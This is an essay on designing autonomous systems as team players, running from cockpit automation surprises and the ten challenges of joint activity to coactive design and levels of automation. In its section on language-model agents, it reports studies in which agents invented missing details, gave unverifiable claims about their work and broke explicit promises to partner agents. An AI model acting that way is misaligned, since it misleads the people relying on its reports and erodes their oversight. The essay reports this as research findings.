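# The Case for Designing Autonomous Systems as Team Players

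## What the researchers defend, and against what

The field of human-autonomy teaming studies how people and autonomous machines work interdependently toward a shared goal. The machines range from autopilots and rescue robots to software that diagnoses faults on spacecraft. Since the 1990s, a group of researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with technology) has argued that such a machine must both do its own part of the job well and support coordination with the people it works with. They call a machine that supports coordination in this way a "team player". Critics reply that talk of teams misleads designers and users, and that even a very capable machine should be a tool under human control.

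The argument grew out of a practical problem in airline cockpits.

### Pilots and the flight management system

In the 1980s airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management system could steer the aircraft along a whole programmed route. Pilots type a sequence of targets into the system, or dial single values for speed, heading or altitude into a panel, and then choose a mode, which determines how the system pursues those targets. The system sometimes changes modes by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed drifts out of a permitted range.

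Earl Wiener reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment worked as advertised and was highly reliable. Pilots had less physical work to do but more planning and monitoring, and he warned that the automation made new and more serious kinds of error possible.

In an earlier survey, Wiener had found that roughly 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still surprised by the automation, and that about 20 percent did not understand all of its modes and features. To get more detail, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same two survey statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe every surprise they could remember.

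One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where they should have begun descending, with the autopilot and vertical navigation mode engaged, the aircraft did not descend. By the time they worked out why, they had passed that point and their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed up to its limit.

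Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation, as this one did, and 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. These counts don't show how often such problems occur, because only 135 of 887 pilots replied and the questionnaire asked them for surprises. Another 54 reports can be explained without a theory of teamwork. The airline was running three versions of the software, each with its own format for entering data, and the computer rejected entries in the wrong format.

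### Automation surprises

By 1998 the same two researchers had evidence from simulator studies and accident investigations as well as the pilots' reports. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists the questions pilots kept asking about their aircraft: what is it doing now, what will it do next, why did it do this, how did I get into this mode? The paper uses the term "automation surprise" for a situation in which the automation takes an action the crew did not expect, or fails to take one they expected.

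A surprise of this kind begins with a wrong entry, or with a mode change that the system makes on its own. From then on, the crew expects the automation to do something other than what it is set to do, though nothing may look wrong for some time. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft flew through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that report the automation's state. By then it could be too late for a comfortable recovery. The risk was greatest when the system acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

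Many designers blamed the pilots for behaving erratically and said the system had performed as designed. Others blamed an excess of automation. Woods and Sarter rejected both diagnoses. Their reason is clearest in the mode error, where a pilot gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. This error requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently from mode to mode and shows the difference poorly. They classed it as a breakdown in coordination between the two, so retraining the pilot or removing the automation would each address only half of the problem.

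The researchers acknowledged that most such breakdowns had no significant consequences, because pilots and airlines had learned to work around the awkward features, and that accidents of this type were rare. They wrote that only future data could show whether such accidents made up a growing part of the remaining risk in aviation.

### How machines became "team players"

The phrase "team player" predates the 1998 report and comes from spaceflight. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, including Woods, (1991) studied NASA software that detects and diagnoses equipment failures in real time, and used their findings to make recommendations for designers of such systems and their displays. A companion volume, *Making intelligent systems team players: Overview for designers*, explained what it means for an intelligent system to be a team player and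 which common design practices hinder this.

The cockpit research gave the phrase "team player" a concrete test by comparing automation with a good human crew. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot silently corrects for the uneven lift until it nears its limit. The pilots then have to take over, unprepared, when the aircraft is already in trouble. Woods and Sarter pointed out that a human pilot at the controls would have mentioned how hard it was becoming to hold the aircraft steady, or a colleague would have seen the effort and asked.

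Woods and Sarter used the term observability for what the silent autopilot lacks. It refers to the mental work a person must do to get meaning out of the data, not just to whether the data is somewhere on the flight deck. The critical test is whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for. The small text labels that show the current mode failed this test; one pilot said changes could creep in unless you stared at the labels. They wanted displays that highlight transitions, show what should happen next, and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. They warned against simply adding alarms, since feedback can also come too often and at the wrong moment. Timing matters because a crew has to monitor and communicate more when something goes wrong, so a machine that is awkward to work with is most burdensome when the crew has the least attention to spare.

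Seeing the problem is of little use to a pilot who can only switch the machine off. Woods and Sarter described the usual arrangement as having a partner who offers only "either you do it or I'll do it". Either the machine does the whole job without the person's knowledge, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. They wanted people to be able to redirect part of the work, either in detail or with a broad correction, while the machine carried on with the rest.

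Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. Directability is the ability of users to redirect the machine's activity fluently when they see a need to step in. They also argued that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative equipment. Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) expanded the two properties into a research programme in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*.

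The cockpit studies show that crews lost track of opaque automation, but they could not test whether crews do better with machines built to the proposed specification, because those machines did not yet exist. In 1998 Woods and Sarter were still asking manufacturers, airlines and regulators to build prototypes and test them.

### Terms

Automation, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* defines it, is the allocation to machines of functions that would otherwise fall to people. Autonomy is harder to pin down. In robotics it often means only that a machine acts without anyone intervening, but that runs together two things which can vary separately:

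- Self-sufficiency is what a machine can do unaided.
- Self-directedness is what it may decide for itself.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) sets out to correct several errors, the first of which is treating autonomy as a single quantity. It separates self-sufficiency, the ability to act without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. A flight management system that flies an entire descent is highly self-sufficient, but it has little self-directedness as long as the pilots set the path, and somewhat more when it changes modes without a command. The distinction matters because a machine with wide permission and modest competence will get into trouble it cannot get out of, and a highly competent machine with no permission to act keeps its operator busy approving things.

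A team is a group whose members have their own roles and depend on one another to pursue a shared goal. Its members do two kinds of work. Taskwork is the job itself, such as flying the approach. Teamwork is the added effort of coordinating with others on the job, such as telling the other pilot that the controls feel heavy. The autopilot on the icy aircraft did its taskwork well but did no teamwork.

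Much of the later quarrel comes from treating "team player" and "teammate" as interchangeable. A team player is a machine that supports coordination with the people it works with; the term does not imply that the machine is humanlike or has equal standing. A teammate is a member of the team with its own role, and whether a machine can be one is disputed. The early texts did not distinguish the terms very carefully. For example, Woods and Sarter also wrote of the machine's "human partner" and of people and automation as "a single team".

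### The opposing view

The best-known critic is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*. He argues that people and computers differ too much for the team to be a good model. Computers bear no legal or moral responsibility, and designers who think of a teammate tend to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do better, such as searching huge databases or sensing what people cannot. He prefers "supertools", highly capable systems that people control and experience as tools, including "tele-bots", devices that a person operates from a distance, like the da Vinci surgical robot. He supports high levels of automation when people keep a high level of control, and praises the Mars rovers for combining the two. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the disagreement to two founding texts of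 computing: J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 essay, which imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report, which treated it as part of a system for extending human intellect.

### Who the defenders are

The defenders come from three disciplines, and each brought its own kind of evidence.

Klein, a psychologist who then ran the research firm Klein Associates, and Woods, at Ohio State University, represent cognitive systems engineering. Sarter and Woods describe it as the study of how people solve problems with tools in real settings such as flight decks and operating rooms. It analyzes people, machines, displays and procedures together as one system. Someone trained in this approach who asks whether the pilot or the computer failed in an accident will almost always also ask how the two interacted.

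Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and Paul Feltovich worked on software agents and robots at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. They wanted to know what a machine must be able to do to coordinate, and how an engineer can turn the answer into requirements. Johnson and Bradshaw's coactive design is the most developed result. Some of the theory came from Herbert Clark's account of joint activity among people using language, which Klein, Feltovich and colleagues generalized in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004).

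Nancy Cooke, a cognitive psychologist at Arizona State University, studies team cognition, which is how a team as a whole notices, decides and remembers, much of it through communication among its members. Her contribution is experimental, and she measured coordination in human teams before she added machines to them.

### Three claims

What these researchers defend is really three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

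The researchers' central design claim is that machines which act on their own should support coordination by letting people see what they are doing, anticipate what they will do, and change it. The claim would fail if machines built this way produced no better results than opaque ones, or if the coordination took more effort than it saved.

The researchers argue that machines need more support for coordination as they gain autonomy. Many buyers of automation expect the reverse, that a sufficiently capable machine will need no attention from people. Bradshaw and colleagues count that expectation among their seven myths; the University of Colorado Boulder's summary of *The Seven Deadly Myths* describes it as the belief that achieving full autonomy removes the need for human collaboration. Woods and Sarter had already argued that greater autonomy and authority without greater observability leads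 to automation surprises. Twenty years later, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) made a similar case to military buyers in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, arguing that automation gives operators additional tasks, including monitoring, so it should not be expected to reduce manpower or training. The researchers' claim about coordination assumes that people remain involved in the work or answerable for its outcome, because otherwise the machine would have no one to coordinate with.

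The claim that "teammate" is a legitimate and useful word for the machine is the easiest to give up. An engineer can build an observable, directable machine and call it a tool, and nothing in the cockpit studies counts against this. Woods and Sarter's model display was the moving map, which shows the planned route and the aircraft's progress along it at a glance. Shneiderman counts information-rich displays among the distinctive strengths of computers, and he could easily call that map part of a supertool. Support for the word "teammate" therefore has to come from its effect on the designers and users who adopt it.

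## What a team player must do

Observability and directability came from one workplace, the flight deck. To specify machines for other workplaces, the researchers needed a general account of how people coordinate, and they built it on the psychologist Herbert Clark's study of conversation. Clark had shown that even talking takes a lot of coordination, because each person has to follow what the other is saying while preparing a reply, and the two have to settle whose turn it is without discussing it. Klein and colleagues extended his analysis to relay races, road traffic and high-school football coaching. They were wary of relying on conversation alone because it leaves out following a plan, taking direction from a leader and the precise timing of a baton pass.

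### Joint activity

The theory is about joint activity, an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate with one another. An activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on one another. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in joint activity, and neither are two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end. The parties need not share a final goal. For example, drivers on a highway only want to reach their own destinations safely, yet they coordinate constantly.

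The intention to work together takes the form of a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to keep coordination going. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a convoy of two cars, adapted from Cohen and Levesque's work on teamwork. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, so he follows Alice, who does. If the two have agreed on this directly, Alice will drive more slowly than usual and pass up a shorter but more complicated route, and neither will turn off without signalling. If a third person arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it, he may decide she is lost when she takes a string of side streets, and stop following. Alice may take a single wrong turn by Bob as a sign that he now knows his way, and drive on.

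The compact commits each party to relax some of its own short-term goals, to repair misunderstandings, and to signal before dropping out. The parties continually renew it through their actions. *Ten Challenges* (2004) lists the compact alongside three other requirements: mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. The longer *Common Ground* chapter treats the compact as the foundation for the other three, but the two accounts differ more in arrangement than in substance.

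Predictability covers what the others will do next, how long they will take and how hard they will find the work. Practised teams acquire it through experience, while organizations with high staff turnover write procedures instead. The cockpit researchers had asked only that the machine be directable, but here people and machines must each be able to direct the other.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and that support their work together. It lets them communicate briefly. For example, a relay runner who calls "stick" does not have to explain that the next runner should reach back with an open hand. The parties bring some common ground with them, gain some from shared experience after they start, and can infer some from the present state of the work. Someone who joins halfway through lacks the shared history and needs another party to supply it.

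### How common ground breaks down

Klein and colleagues say that common ground continually erodes because people see different data and interpret it differently. In one of their examples, researchers gave an airline crew a simulated fuel leak in one wing. Such a leak is unlikely, and the crew suspected the gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would lighten that wing and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, which seemed to confirm that the gauge was faulty. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they really were losing fuel.

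At the debriefing, the captain and the flight engineer heard that "no" on the videotape and thought they had found the culprit. The first officer asked for the tape to be rewound. He explained that the aircraft had been handling poorly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he lost track of the discussion. He had assumed the other two knew about the leak. He could keep the aircraft level, so he had answered honestly that he wasn't having trouble.

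The chapter calls this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realize he is supposed to know it, so he never asks. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation and interprets everything the other does on that assumption, until something happens that makes no sense.

In Clark's "joint action ladder", the recipient of a message must attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts appropriately on a message has almost certainly understood it, so evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones. Inferring in the other direction is risky, because a message can be delivered without being understood. Klein and colleagues doubt that asking recipients to report back what they understood is a general remedy. In one of their cases, an assistant who was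 asked to pass on a "presentation" sent the slides without the exercise handouts. She was sure she knew what the word meant, so she had no reason to check. Explaining the purpose, which was for a colleague to run the same session elsewhere, would have worked better.

The fuel leak also complicates the argument about silent autopilots. Woods and Sarter had expected a human pilot to mention that the aircraft was hard to hold, or a colleague to ask. In the fuel leak, a colleague did ask, and the information still did not get across. The theory therefore holds machines to the standard of a well-coordinated crew, which real crews do not always meet.

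### Agreeing on the work

*Ten Challenges* turned this account of how people work together into requirements for software agents and robots. The first is that a machine must keep the Basic Compact, which means understanding and accepting the joint goals and its own role, helping to maintain common ground, and signaling when it cannot or will not continue. Without that signal, people keep relying on a machine that has stopped doing its part.

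By 2004 software agents could do a limited version of this among themselves. Their designers gave them an explicit formal model of shared intentions, under which a failing agent notifies the rest. People do not work from such a model. Klein and colleagues give the example of a web service for driving directions, which could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what a particular traveller already knows of the area and which landmarks she would recognize.

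Goal negotiation, the seventh challenge, becomes necessary when circumstances change. The machine must show people which goals it is pursuing and which it could pursue instead, so that they can help choose. If it cannot represent or change its goals, it will continue with a plan that no longer suits the situation. The planning software of the time made this difficult because it took in a fixed set of goals and returned a supposedly complete plan.

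The eighth challenge is to bring the same openness to planning and execution. Designers should treat every plan as tentative and let people and machines revise it while they carry it out. Revising a plan midway is hard because the participants have completed different parts of it, so each needs a different new instruction. The researchers pointed to a promising start by James Allen and George Ferguson, whose "collaboration management agent" tracked the overall plan for mixed teams of people and robots, looked for likely failures and reassigned work.

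### Reading the people

Coordination also requires the machine to have an adequate model of the other participants, which is the second challenge. The model should cover whether they are proceeding normally, are stuck, or have already worked around a disruption. Without it, the machine cannot tell a person who needs help from one who is merely busy.

The sixth challenge is to interpret people's signals, which a team player must do to keep its model of them current. Human colleagues draw conclusions from a pause, a quickened pace or a mark on a shared display. In 2004, few machines were designed to interpret their operators' signals. Some researchers hoped to infer a person's mental state from physiological sensors, but Woods and the aviation researcher Charles Billings doubted that machines that changed their behaviour in response to such readings would be worth having.

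Even a perfect measurement of the operator's pulse would not show what she expects to happen. Klein and colleagues describe pilots who make a choice without realizing that it will have consequences later in the flight. An ideal partner would warn them of exactly the consequences they had not foreseen, so it would need a way to tell which ones they had foreseen.

### Status, prediction and control

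The fifth challenge is to make the machine's targets, capacities, intentions and upcoming actions obvious. This conflicts with the advice to build automation that people barely notice. People can often guess what a colleague will do by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, but this works badly with machines.

Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which software did not do what pilots expected. A pilot programs an approach to one runway, including altitude limits for points along the way. Air traffic control then assigns a different runway, and the pilot enters the change. The altitude limits still apply, and a human colleague would keep to them, but the software deletes them. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and another 12 noticed too late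 to prevent the aircraft from violating the limits.

That software would have behaved the same way every time, so predictability, the third challenge, depends on what the person knows as well as on how regular the machine is. A machine must not act erratically or out of people's sight, and it should also be able to predict what people will do. Otherwise, people cannot plan their own part of the work around it.

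People readily hand tasks to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see. A more intelligent machine is harder to predict because it has more possible responses to a given situation. Adapting to its operator's working style can also make a machine a worse partner, since what the operator has learned about it may no longer hold. Klein suggested that operators might respond by becoming reluctant to adapt their own behaviour.

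Directability, the fourth challenge, offers a partial remedy. The researchers favoured "policies", explicit limits on what an agent may do, which people can change while it is running. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so a faulty agent cannot bypass them. The agent may still surprise its users within the limits, but not in the ways that worry them most. Without such control, people face the same all-or-nothing choice that pilots did. Klein and colleagues saw that letting the system adjust its own limits as circumstances change would bring back the unpredictability that the limits were supposed to contain.

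### Attention and coordination costs

Every signal takes up someone's attention. The ninth challenge is that a machine must help direct people to what matters without overwhelming them with minor messages. If it works silently, they have to discover changes for themselves.

Judging when to interrupt is hard because it depends on what the other person is doing as well as on the message. Before contacting a colleague on another subsystem, flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center would listen in on that colleague's voice channel to gauge how busy he was. Technology can remove such clues. In an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared map, but the brigade commander could not see whether one of his staff had noticed it. He radioed the officer to make sure, doing an aide's job himself.

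The commander's call is an example of a coordination cost, the time and effort that people spend on working together as distinct from the job itself. Klein and colleagues list several kinds:

- waiting for someone else to finish
- managing a handoff
- continuing in the wrong direction until news of a change arrives
- tracing a fault through a system with many moving parts

A relay team covers 400 metres with four runners. With 24 fresh runners, it would lose more time in the handoffs than it gained.

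The tenth challenge is to limit the effort that coordination takes. Common ground helps, because people who understand each other can use shorthand. Signaling less saves effort only for a while, since it makes a breakdown more likely. A machine should conform to its operators' needs rather than the reverse, but it can easily impose small burdens on them. The chapter mentions a physician who must watch a monitor for thirty seconds to see a drug's effect, where a glance used to be enough. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, had shown one way to account for such burdens, with software that weighed the expected value of interrupting a person against the expected disruption.

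The tenth challenge also limits the other nine, because a machine that explained every action and confirmed every assumption would meet several of them but be intolerable to work with.

### An autopilot in icing conditions

The silent autopilot on the icy aircraft fails to meet most of these demands. A better one would have to reveal its status by showing how much correction it was applying and how much it had left. The crew could then predict when it would reach its limit. It would also have to draw their attention to the trend while they were busy with other things, and let them redirect it without switching it off. The Basic Compact requires a party to signal before it drops out, but the actual autopilot gives no clear signal until it does.

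Designers usually propose an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a set threshold. Klein and colleagues argue that any fixed threshold will be wrong much of the time. If it is low, the alarm sounds in ordinary turbulence and the crew learn to ignore it, and if it is high, the alarm leaves them little time to respond. Designers have also tried a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but users usually remove it as a nuisance. A useful alert would indicate that the machine is having trouble but has not yet failed, which requires judging how its effort compares with what is normal in the circumstances.

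A real accident followed a similar course, though the researchers do not cite it. *Embraer EMB-120RT*, by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the crash of Comair Flight 3272 near Detroit in January 1997. The aircraft was turning left on autopilot at 4,000 feet. When the bank passed 23 degrees, the control wheel moved to the right as the autopilot tried to stop the roll, but the bank kept increasing. It was beyond 45 degrees when the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to 140 degrees and dived into a field, killing all 29 people on board.

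The stall warning was a threshold alarm. Ice raises the speed at which a wing stalls, but this aircraft's warning was not adjusted for ice, and it came at about the moment the autopilot disengaged. On some aircraft, the warning shifts to a higher speed once the ice protection system is activated, but even that depends on the crew recognizing the ice. According to the FAA's *Comair Findings*, the pilots had not turned on the wing de-icing boots, probably because they did not perceive that significant ice was forming.

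The crash cannot prove the researchers' case. Investigators named inadequate certification standards, de-icing procedures and minimum airspeeds as the probable cause, and the crew's low speed as a contributing factor. Nobody can know whether an earlier signal from the autopilot would have given the pilots enough time.

Sarter and her colleagues avoided the threshold problem by using tactile cues, which let a pilot stay peripherally aware of what the automation is doing without interrupting other work. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much activity is too much, because the pilot can judge what is unusual at that moment.

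### The limits the researchers accepted

Klein and colleagues did not expect machines to meet all these demands. They wrote that no automation existing or expected in 2004 could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. They could imagine, with some stretching, future agents joining with diminished capability, as a young child can. *Ten Challenges* also compares such agents to novices. Such a partner takes words too literally, misses much of what is going on, anticipates poorly and has no feeling for nuance.

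The chapter describes a five-year-old helping to wash the dishes. The adult still has at least as much work, but it is now supervising the child instead of washing dishes. Similarly, someone who works with a limited machine has to make up for what it fails to detect, and does most of the coordinating.

Billings and Woods argued that people are so much better than machines at coordinating that human-agent teams will always be difficult to design. William Clancey, who studied software assistants for field scientists, objected to the language of teamwork. In his view, true collaboration requires a consciousness that allows someone to have a personal project, whereas an agent has only a task, so he preferred the word "assistant". Klein and his co-authors sympathized but kept the language of teamwork because they thought it would help developers prevent surprises.

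Clancey's objection is strongest against the first challenge, where a machine is supposed to accept shared goals. The asymmetry matters most where a machine must understand people, such as when modelling them, interpreting their signals and negotiating goals. Revealing status and accepting direction require much less. Neither a gauge that displays the autopilot's remaining authority nor a control that lets the pilot correct one part of the automation's work requires any understanding of the pilot. An engineer who accepts everything Billings and Woods claimed can still build a substantial part of the list.

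### What language models have changed

Language was one of the barriers, but it largely no longer is. Agents based on large language models accept instructions in ordinary sentences, use software tools to carry them out, and can take corrections mid-task. The traveller who wants the least confusing route can now ask for it in those words. To answer well, the agent still has to find out what she knows, and recent research suggests agents are poor at this.

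*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognize when they should not act, reviews earlier studies of clarification. In one, models struggled to ask good questions even when they had detected an ambiguous request. In another, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In a third, agents given requests with necessary details removed tended to invent the missing values and proceed. This behaviour can cause a breakdown in common ground, because the user sees no question and concludes that the agent had everything it needed.

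*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that one explanation is training. Developers train models mainly to answer questions and not to decide when to ask one, so the models fall back on generic, safe questions. The paper proposes scoring a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model gives to what the user actually wants. A question about something the model could already infer would score low. This makes part of the tenth challenge measurable, though a full score would also subtract something for the user's time.

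The most detailed evidence on reporting status and keeping promises comes from agents that work with other agents. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. The two agents in each pair had to add different features to the same software. Each worked in its own copy and could message its partner at any time, but could not see its partner's assignment. The features were compatible, but the code for them often overlapped. The researchers merged the two agents' code and ran the tests for both features.

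Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features itself. Exchanging messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that some agents left direct questions unanswered, reported too late to affect a decision, or sent repetitive status updates that gave their partner nothing to act on. Agents also made claims about their code that their partner could not verify, and broke explicit promises.

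*AECP* (2026), a later paper on communication between coding agents, identifies the same failure when agents break promises and when they don't build on plans a partner has told them about. In both cases, the message got through, but the agent's later actions were inconsistent with it. These agents fail at the top of Clark's ladder. Among people, a sensible reply is good evidence of understanding and a fair sign of what the speaker will do, but an agent can give a sensible reply and then do something else. Fluent language may make the risky inference from reply to action more tempting, because it removes the clumsiness that used to warn people how little a machine had understood.

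Part of the CooperBench gap comes simply from dividing the job, since the single agent had both assignments in view and nobody to coordinate with. All five models date from 2025. Khatua and colleagues theorize that agents need the same abilities to cooperate with people as with each other, but they tested only cooperation between agents. A person might do better with such an agent by noticing a vague report and pressing for detail. That would be the compensation Klein and his co-authors described, and the person would still be doing the extra work.

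The evidence from 2026 shows that the asymmetry remains, but in different abilities. Agents now have the language to help negotiate goals and report what they are doing. They are still unreliable at recognizing when they lack information, judging what a partner needs to hear, and doing what they said they would do.

### A later list

Practitioners used this work less than the researchers had hoped. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) partly blamed their own field for not translating forty years of findings into language and tools that designers could use. They offered a "partial and preliminary" list of ten requirements that machines must meet to support joint activity. After further work on such requirements with practitioners, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) published fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics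 for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. These heuristics correspond roughly to the challenges of 2004 as follows.

| Challenge of 2004 | Closest heuristics of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | In part: conveying anomaly and misalignment |
| Adequate models of the others | None |
| Predictability | Predictable automation behaviour |
| Directability | Deferring to people; letting people vary their involvement |
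| Revealing status and intentions | Clear modes and mode changes; general and case-by-case explanations |
| Interpreting signals | None |
| Goal negotiation | None |
| Collaborative planning | In part: letting people vary their involvement |
| Attention management | Distinguishable signals; patterns that stand out |
| Cost control | Minimum assertiveness |

The remaining four heuristics are that displays should match the complexity of the real situation, put data in context, show the big picture together with the details, and let people move easily between perspectives.

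The later list mostly drops the demand that machines understand people. It covers what a display should let a person see and do, and it replaces mutual direction with the machine's deference to people. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people must be able to take full control because they are responsible for the outcome. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. They also insist that an override is not enough if people are too busy to use it, because those people will then be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled.

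The heuristic on misalignment corrects a weakness in the Basic Compact. The Compact requires a machine to signal when it can no longer do its part, but Jalaeian and colleagues hold that automation cannot reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong. For example, a car with mud on its sensors may detect obstacles on a clear road and have no indication of a fault. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore want the display to show the machine's interpretation next to other information about the situation, so that a person can spot the mismatch. The same approach would suit an agent that invents missing details, since the agent will not report an error it hasn't detected.

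The 2025 list replaces the choice between silence and an alarm with a scale of assertiveness. A display can do nothing, show information neutrally, highlight it, recommend an action, interrupt, block further work or take over. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to be conservative, because a forceful but misleading message can seriously harm human performance. They class any technology that filters information or draws inferences, including all artificial intelligence, as at least moderately assertive.

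Eight practitioners tried the preliminary requirements on five designs, and another thirteen used the revised version to rate two technologies each. Their comments led to changes in the heuristics. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation in practice. Neither round tested whether people work better with machines that follow the heuristics than with machines that violate them.

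## Designing for interdependence instead of levels of autonomy

The ten challenges and the later heuristics list the qualities of a good machine partner, but an engineer still has to work out which of them a robot needs for a particular job. Coactive design is a method for working that out. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argued in *Coactive Design* that lists of team virtues, such as clear roles and effective communication, give engineers little they can build. They proposed starting from what the people and machines on a job need from one another and deriving the machine's abilities from that.

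Engineers more often start from the machine. They assign each part of the job to the person or the machine, depending on which does it better, or they decide how much of the job the machine should do alone.

### Dividing up the job

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared the strengths of people and machines in a report on air traffic control. Such lists are nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In the list in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people are better at exercising judgment and reasoning inductively, and machines are better at responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly. A designer using such a list gives each function to whichever performs it better.

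But whether a person or a machine does a task better can depend on the situation. A robot may navigate an office well and fail outdoors. Engineers responded with "adjustable autonomy", in which tasks move between person and machine during the work. Johnson and Bradshaw's group had built such systems for years. They found it hard to decide which tasks to shift and when, and even harder to predict how a shift would affect everything else.

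Johnson and colleagues' main objection applies to both fixed and flexible divisions of work between people and machines. They cite the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that coordination problems disappear if task assignment is taken literally. In practice, when a machine takes over a step, someone still has to tell it what is wanted, track its progress, and notice if the result is wrong. Christoffersen and Woods used the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person in some activity without changing the rest of the work.

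### Ranking machines by level

Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots. The condensed version has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision without help. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then reports to the person. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

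Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected that such a scale measures how much a machine does alone and leaves out what the parties need from each other. It ranks taskwork, such as choosing an action, on the same scale as teamwork, such as telling the person what happened. The order of the levels is also doubtful. A computer that gathers options seems less autonomous than one that picks among them, but it may have more influence over the result if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are.

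A machine's rank also depends on the observer's perspective and how they define the task. If a computer finds the options, selects one and carries it out, but only when a person requests and approves each step, the scale puts it somewhere in the middle. The computer is fully autonomous in terms of self-sufficiency, since it does all of the taskwork, but has no autonomy in terms of self-directedness. Some robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could follow a road but not cope with traffic. People might call those cars semi-autonomous, but they become fully autonomous if the task is redefined as following an empty road.

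Some of this criticism applies more to the condensed scale than to the original. Sheridan and Verplank's table was three pages long and had arrows linking what the person did to what the computer did. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers dropped the arrows and applied the levels to whole systems. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

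The most important objection for a designer is that the levels don't show what a person loses when a system moves from one level to another. Suppose a computer used to gather options and wait for the person to ask it to choose, but the designer now lets it choose without waiting. This counts as more automation on the scale, but Johnson and colleagues point out that the person can no longer start or hold back the choice, or see the options. Both abilities had let the person use their knowledge to improve the outcome. A designer who has only the levels as a guide must build different versions and compare the results.

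### More than mutual need

Johnson and colleagues begin their alternative with capacity, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an activity requires. A robot that fetches drinks needs the refrigerator's location, the ability to open it, and enough battery charge for the trip. A party that lacks some required capacity is dependent. To make a robot more autonomous, engineers supply the capacity it lacks.

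They define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage dependencies in joint activity. The usual definition, that each party needs the other, misses much of this. A blind person who gets a guide dog depends on it for navigation, a need that existed before the dog arrived. Working with the dog creates a new dependency, because the person must be able to control where it leads. That dependency would end if the person stopped using the dog. Similarly, whenever a designer has a machine fill a gap, the arrangement creates new needs, which may call for further arrangements.

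The relationship also depends on the shared activity. A locomotive can travel without a freight car and needs one only when the job is to move freight. The coupling then has to fit both vehicles and bear the load.

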